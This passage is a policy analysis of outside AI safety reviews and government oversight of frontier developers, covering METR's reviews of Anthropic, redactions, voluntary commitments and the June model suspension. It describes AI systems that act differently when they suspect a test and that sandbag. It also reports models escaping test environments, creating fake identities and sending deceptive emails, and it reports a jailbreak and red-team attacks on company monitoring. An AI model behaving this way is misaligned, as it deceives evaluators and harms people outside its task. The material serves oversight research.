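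Within days Anthropic announced more generous terms for some evaluators. It is creating three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third, which so far includes only METR, adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report.

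According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the top tier to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but less power, because it works at Anthropic by Anthropic's agreement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government inspectors.

Editing can also change a report without altering its conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face breach and removed nonpublic data, according to RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. Readers cannot easily check this without the earlier draft.

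### METR at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026, showing what a skilled reviewer can achieve with a willing developer. In March, METR (2026) published its review of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and the lack of detail in the answers.

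The most ambitious review ran from August 12 to October 29. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. If AI is speeding up its own development, risks may grow faster than people can create safeguards or write laws.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staffing data, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. The review resembled the second assurance level in its length and use of internal documents, but METR did not rerun the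 tests on which much of the analysis depended.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next year, though it was not confident it had looked in all the right places.

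The main public evidence is a composite score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's preferred analysis, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls little weight. Faster individual work does not translate directly into faster progress, because ten quick experiments can all fail or wait weeks for the same computers.

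METR's disagreement with Anthropic was about a threshold, a twofold speedup from AI. Anthropic's public August report put the speedup below that. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded, KSL reports, that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

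A legal duty that began at a factor of two would have been very hard to apply to this evidence. If the total acceleration is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone produces a factor of 1.8, just below the threshold. If the total is 2.5 and AI's share is the same, AI alone produces 2.2, which is above it. Both totals are well within METR's range. A statute should therefore specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, for example by applying the duty once a reviewer finds it plausible that the developer has crossed the threshold.

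Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions, list the important redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

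Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument against publishing everything, but it is a weak reason to withhold the evidence from a government agency that can keep secrets. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

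A law could require reviewers to send the agency the full report and publish a redacted version. Illinois does not give its officials a right to the unredacted audit. Reviewers should also be able to tell the agency when they consider a redaction unjustified.

Redactions vary with the subject and the contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from exceptions identified in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's October terms limit redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Those terms do not cover the acceleration assessment, which began earlier. Evidence about the pace of research may not fit these categories, so a similar assessment under the new terms might reveal more.

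### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and better access does not solve this problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators therefore have few results from cases where the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, although the finding does not show that suspicion made the model behave better.

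The effect could be large. Suppose Heron takes a prohibited action in 2% of real tasks but only 0.1% of tasks it classifies as likely tests, and it classifies 96% of tests this way. The evaluators would see prohibited actions in about 0.18% of tests, one-eleventh of the real rate. In 1,000 tests, they would expect to see fewer than two. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

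Test awareness causes the most trouble for reviews of how a model tends to behave. When a review tests a capability, such as breaking into a network, success is still good evidence because a model cannot fake a working attack on a sound test. Failure is weaker evidence because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Auditors at the second assurance level use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which auditors at the first level usually cannot do.

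Reviewers can make tests more realistic, study records of real use inside the company, and examine the monitoring that should catch misbehavior after deployment. METR has examined such monitoring at two developers. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In a later three-week exercise, METR worked with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to target OpenAI's monitoring. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This kind of review remains useful even if the model always recognizes an evaluation, because the testers are attacking the company's defenses rather than testing the model's behavior.

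### From a finding to a consequence

Suppose a reviewer sends Heron 200 dangerous requests and gets a usable answer to 12 of them, or 6%. The developer's framework allows 1%. The law could attach any of four consequences to this finding.

| Consequence | What happens to Heron | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The reviewer posts the result, and Heron stays on sale | The developer can accept the bad press |
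| Duty to respond | The developer explains within 14 days what it will do, or why it will do nothing | A reply can be polite and empty |
| Required fix | The developer has 30 days to reduce the rate to 1%, and the reviewer tests again | Users remain exposed for 30 days, and the developer may fix only the tested requests |
| Suspension | Heron goes offline until it passes | A mistaken finding is very expensive |

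More severe consequences should require stronger evidence. If the filters let through only 1% of requests, the chance of 12 or more failures in 200 attempts would be about one in a million, so 12 failures are strong evidence that the filters exceed the 1% limit. Three failures, or 1.5%, would be much weaker evidence, because filters that exactly meet the limit would produce three or more about 32% of the time. Automatic suspension whenever the measured rate exceeded the limit would often punish a developer that had complied. A better rule would let the reviewer publish the first result at once but require a larger test before suspension.

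A severe consequence also puts pressure on the reviewer. Taking Heron offline for 30 days would cost its developer $150 million in revenue, 150 times the price of a second-level audit. A private auditor might hesitate to make a finding that automatically did its client that much harm, and the client would have a strong reason to sue. It is safer for the reviewer to report the facts and for a public agency to decide on suspension, with a short deadline and a right of appeal for the developer.

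The consequence should also match the type of finding. METR's May criticism was that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion, which is different from finding the models dangerous. The natural remedy would be to make the company redo the analysis. If the company had not yet decided whether to deploy the model, it could wait until the reviewer accepted the new analysis. If the model was already in use, suspending it only because of a weak survey would be excessive. Evidence that a safeguard fails justifies requiring a fix, and a credible risk of severe and irreversible harm justifies suspension.

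Homewood and colleagues consider several possible consequences of a compliance review. Delaying a release for noncompliance in key areas fits Heron best. A missing page in a policy document should not stop a release, but filters that miss six times as many requests as promised probably should.

### Whether testing changes what companies do

One objection to this approach is that testing alone does not change a company's behavior. A developer can commission a review, publish a summary and still release the model on the planned date. METR's 2026 reviews had no legal consequences, and its estimate that research had accelerated did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Compulsory testing could make matters worse if customers or legislators assumed that any model that had been reviewed had also passed.

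Another experiment in Gujarat supports part of this objection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled the rate of government inspections at a group of plants and had the regulator assign the additional inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, probably, the researchers thought, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator had targeted itself. More testing therefore achieves little if it is directed at the wrong places, which favors giving AI reviewers some freedom to follow up on whatever worries them.

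The earlier experiment is more encouraging, because plants cut their pollution when auditors reported it truthfully. But those reports went to a state pollution board that could close a plant, and no authority in the United States has equivalent power over frontier developers.

Reviews can also lead to improvements before their findings are published. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes, and both monitoring exercises gave developers information about weaknesses they had good reason to correct. Publication can also influence a company. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and it had already been planning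 to report where it stood, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

How much a review achieves by itself depends on why the developer made the mistake. If Heron's developer does not know about a gap in its monitoring, telling it may be enough. If it knows about the gap but has decided that a repair would cost too much, another report will not change that decision, and only a requirement to fix the gap or a credible threat of suspension is likely to.

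## What developers do voluntarily and how well they keep to it

No frontier AI law in the United States yet lets an official order a developer to fix a dangerous gap, so most fixes depend on the developer's own promises and judgment. In 2026 developers voluntarily paused training runs, held back a flagship model and gave government scientists early access to other models. They also rewrote several promises that had become hard to keep.

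### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. As the National Law Review describes it, the one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, including whether it gets into computer systems in unintended ways
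- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The wording on unintended access followed several accidents. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

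The accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It does say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

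Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main author, according to press accounts compiled in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

The signatories agreed on the first deadlines at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

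| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

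Auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check, and the company writes those standards itself. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee first met in March would not have broken its commitment.

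California can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its safety framework, but the same promise in the White House accord has less legal force. A developer that wants flexibility therefore has a reason to make the promise only in the accord.

### Testing by government institutes

Some developers also let CAISI, the federal testing center, examine their models before release. By May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model despite a worrying result.

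In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a second route, under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order specifies that its section on this framework does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

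Leading companies accepted the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its terms based on sources and press reports. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though one source said nobody had clearly defined either term. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and their own employees would have limited access to it during the review.

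That last term would be an unusually strong limit on internal deployment, but it would take effect late. If Heron's developer submitted the model in May, its engineers would lose a tool they had used since March. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight releases, which most need outside review.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints could be right, because a formally voluntary review can become hard to refuse if customers start to expect government approval, and outsiders cannot judge whether that is happening without seeing the terms. CBS News' *White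 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September.

CAISI has become weaker and less open. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain systems, and Congress had begun asking why. It had lost staff and had no permanent director. The story puts its annual budget at $10 million, less than the $15 million Sexton gave and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

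The British institute still publishes some of its results, including embarrassing ones. In July 2026 it found that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the episode raises doubts about its own precautions as well as about the models. Because it published the results, other testers could learn from the mistake.

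Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. Under the bill he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing or substantially modifying it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. A slow agency therefore could not block a release by doing nothing, but an understaffed one would let models through unexamined.

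### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the most detailed voluntary frameworks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists dangerous abilities and gives Anthropic's own plans for each, alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The table shows part of the entry for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
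|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Run ambitious research projects on security | Show that even teams backed by leading states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe |
| Malicious insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems | Show that even the chief executive could not get around the controls |
| Dangerous goals in the model | Assess behavior systematically and try to defeat its own tests | Show, to a very high standard of evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

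Anthropic could do all the work in the middle column and still not achieve the results in the right-hand column, such as being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

The company justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Suppose criminals send Heron 1,000 dangerous requests a month and its filters let through 1% of them, or ten. If the developer takes Heron offline, 800 of those requests might go to a rival whose filters let through 3%, or 24, in which case the pause would more than double the harm.

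The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own work. If Heron might break out of its test environment during training, pausing the run removes that risk whatever competitors do. Every developer can also make the same argument by pointing to the others. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In July, more than 1,200 frontier-lab employees also looked beyond their own companies, asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

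### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions.

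Anthropic's management decides whether the first condition is met. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that the report meets the second. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers are a real check on management, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and nobody outside the company can require a review.

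When the rule applies, the reviewers see the whole report apart from a few redactions made for legal reasons, and they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. If Heron's developer had this policy and sent its report to the board on March 1, the reviewers might publish on April 7, and the policy would not require the developer to hold Heron back in the meantime.

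In November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. A year at double the rate would bring two years' worth of progress and multiply the scale by 81.

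The statement triggered the plans in the middle column and two commitments that depend on competitors, but it did not oblige Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such evidence, which is hard to get.

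On the natural reading, the statement also meets the first condition for a compulsory review. Anthropic could argue that no current model has crossed the threshold, because "highly capable" describes a model, while Anthropic based its statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy's summary of its plans suggests that a review is required, since it mentions external review at this threshold without any condition about redactions, but according to a footnote, the summary adds nothing to the detailed rules.

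No such review appears to have been published by early December. METR's November review does not count, because it covered only one section of the August risk report, which came out before the statement. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027, and comments on it could arrive as late as March. If Anthropic could block publication of those comments, as it can with SecureBio's review, that would be hard to reconcile with the freedom the policy promises reviewers.

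### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI showed more visible restraint in 2026 than any American law required. It paused for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach. After a research model gained limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra later that month but shelved it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

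OpenAI then changed its procedures. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It has also introduced safety cases, alongside its internal reviews before staff use and before release.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can act quickly and against its immediate commercial interest. They mostly concerned risks from OpenAI's own systems, which a pause can reduce even if no other developer pauses.

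Outsiders know much less about how well the decisions worked. If California's lawsuit is accurate about the two-hour delay in September, the delay was in deciding to stop, and a system that stops within 35 seconds of a halt order would not have shortened it. OpenAI chose both the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and the standard for passing them. It published test results when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the public had to trust that it had applied the same standard to both models.

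### Measuring compliance

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well companies keep such promises. Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, including security testing before release, and nine more companies joined later. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave companies credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed.

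The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The low score in this study shows that the public could not tell whether most of these companies had kept one of their most important commitments two years after the first of them made it. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Heron's developer could guard its weights superbly and still get no points if it published nothing about how it did so, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details from thieves.

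Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, by METR's count. Publishing a framework is a poor guide to how much a company has promised, because only nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and seven committed the company to testing in a way that draws out a model's full abilities.

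In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies against the panel's own view of good practice, so a company can keep every promise and still do badly. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and five of the eight companies got grades in the D range.

None of the scorers in these exercises had access to the companies' internal records, so their scores reflect openness as much as safety. An auditor with access could find that a company is more or less careful than its disclosures suggest.

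### Promises that changed

A company can also keep its promises by changing them first. The table gives examples from the change log of Anthropic's policy.

| Date | Earlier promise | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reassess a model after three months of improvements | Reassess it after six months of improvements | Frequent deadlines left too little time to develop better tests |
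| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| February 2026 | Reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors do | Delay only in listed situations that depend on competitors, and consider a pause in others | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
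| July 2026 | Share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Share them with at least 200 employees | Some evidence is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company |

The February change was the largest. GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. METR's December 2025 survey counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development because it used the version that the February rewrite replaced.

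Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers could still easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. This is a fair defense against a charge of bad faith, but it also means that the old promise was weaker than it looked.

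OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Some revisions have tightened the rules. Anthropic has given the Trust power over external reviews and now has to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. The change to its definition of the automated research threshold is harder to classify. The July version clarified that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they were only keeping progress from slowing down. Anthropic could have used that wording to put off a decision, but it declared the threshold met four months later. The declaration had far milder consequences for the company than it would have had under a policy that required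 a pause.

### Speed and cost

Supporters of voluntary practice argue that it is faster and better informed than law. The 2026 record supports the claim about speed. The accord's signatories had 93 days from signing to hire an outside auditor, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. OpenAI halted its runs without waiting for an agency to understand what had gone wrong. Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice since February as staff found problems with the wording, and a legislature could hardly have amended a law that quickly.

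Critics reply that voluntary restraint lasts only while companies lose little by it. None of OpenAI's pauses took a product off the market, and the company was selling a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of the planned release. At $5 million a day, delaying Heron's launch by two weeks would cost its developer $70 million in revenue, and delaying it by a year would cost about $1.8 billion. A developer willing to accept the first loss might not accept the second. Companies have also been more willing to publish frameworks than to commit to halting development. Anthropic's February rewrite supports the critics most directly, because the company gave up an unconditional promise once it expected that keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

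Shelving a flagship model for even a few weeks is expensive when competition is fierce, so critics go too far if they mean that developers are cautious only when it costs them nothing. But no frontier developer is yet known to have voluntarily given up a year of revenue for safety, and it would be unwise to rely on one doing so.

Developers should therefore continue to decide on measures that need speed and detailed knowledge, such as halting a run or replacing a filter. The law can make binding the promises that most of them have already made, including the outside auditor in the accord. That would require little new from the six signatories. It would mainly affect Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, and any signatory that later wanted to stop.

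## Legal limits on compulsion and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

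### The legal basis and the stated reason

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs an export license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

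Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the order badly, since the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as France.

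It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, which the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face, at least for weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already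 covered it.

Lutnick's letter mentioned a fear that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software flaws and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

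Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreign spies. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government did not publish any tests of its own.

### What review Anthropic had, and what ended the suspension

US and British government testers and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, but that work did not protect Anthropic from the suspension in June. The company had no hearing or appeal within the Commerce Department, and its technical staff had to negotiate with officials instead. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier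 Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the federal testing center, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they judged both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick let some US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Access to Fable returned on July 1.

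In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The dispute therefore left Anthropic with continuing duties that no legislature had debated.

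A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). No ruling on that argument is known, and the government could argue, as it has before, that lifting the order left the court nothing to decide. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had dropped its policy of denying the exporter licenses. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) recounts that the government also argued mootness in a long dispute over files for 3-D printed guns. Officials can therefore use a power they may not have, get what they want, and withdraw before a judge rules on whether they had it.

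### Vetting without published rules

The executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the suspension disclaimed compulsory licensing, but that disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. One clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government.

OpenAI faced milder restrictions. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic's models suspended. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organizations with early access under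 the informal process and found no published criteria for choosing them. The August framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown, among other things, whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics who disagree about most AI policy objected to the same things. The libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what had made it safe again. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but fears that officials could misuse this one, for example by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that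 even the administration did not know what a company had to do to satisfy it.

Supporters of stronger safety rules had a different complaint. While the plan was still under discussion, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also thought that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge, and that leaving the judgment to intelligence officials and large companies would be no better. These criticisms are compatible, because under an informal system a president who disliked Heron's developer could block a safe model, and a friendlier successor could let a dangerous one through.

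In the administration's defense, officials who believed the Amazon report had no statute designed for the problem, so they could use a doubtful power or do nothing. Just Security similarly argued that without broader safety rules, the department might have no option except private, one-off orders.

De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the testing methods secret, as export law long did with encryption strength. Reviews would also have a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons.

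### Compelled disclosure

Congress could grant the authority that was doubtful in June. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system would need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide a question of such importance. But the Constitution limits what Congress and the states may compel, including publication, the mildest requirement.

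The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a business's services, as long as they reasonably serve a public interest and are not unduly burdensome. Test results and incident dates seem to fit this description, but a company's opinion about the probability of a catastrophe may not.

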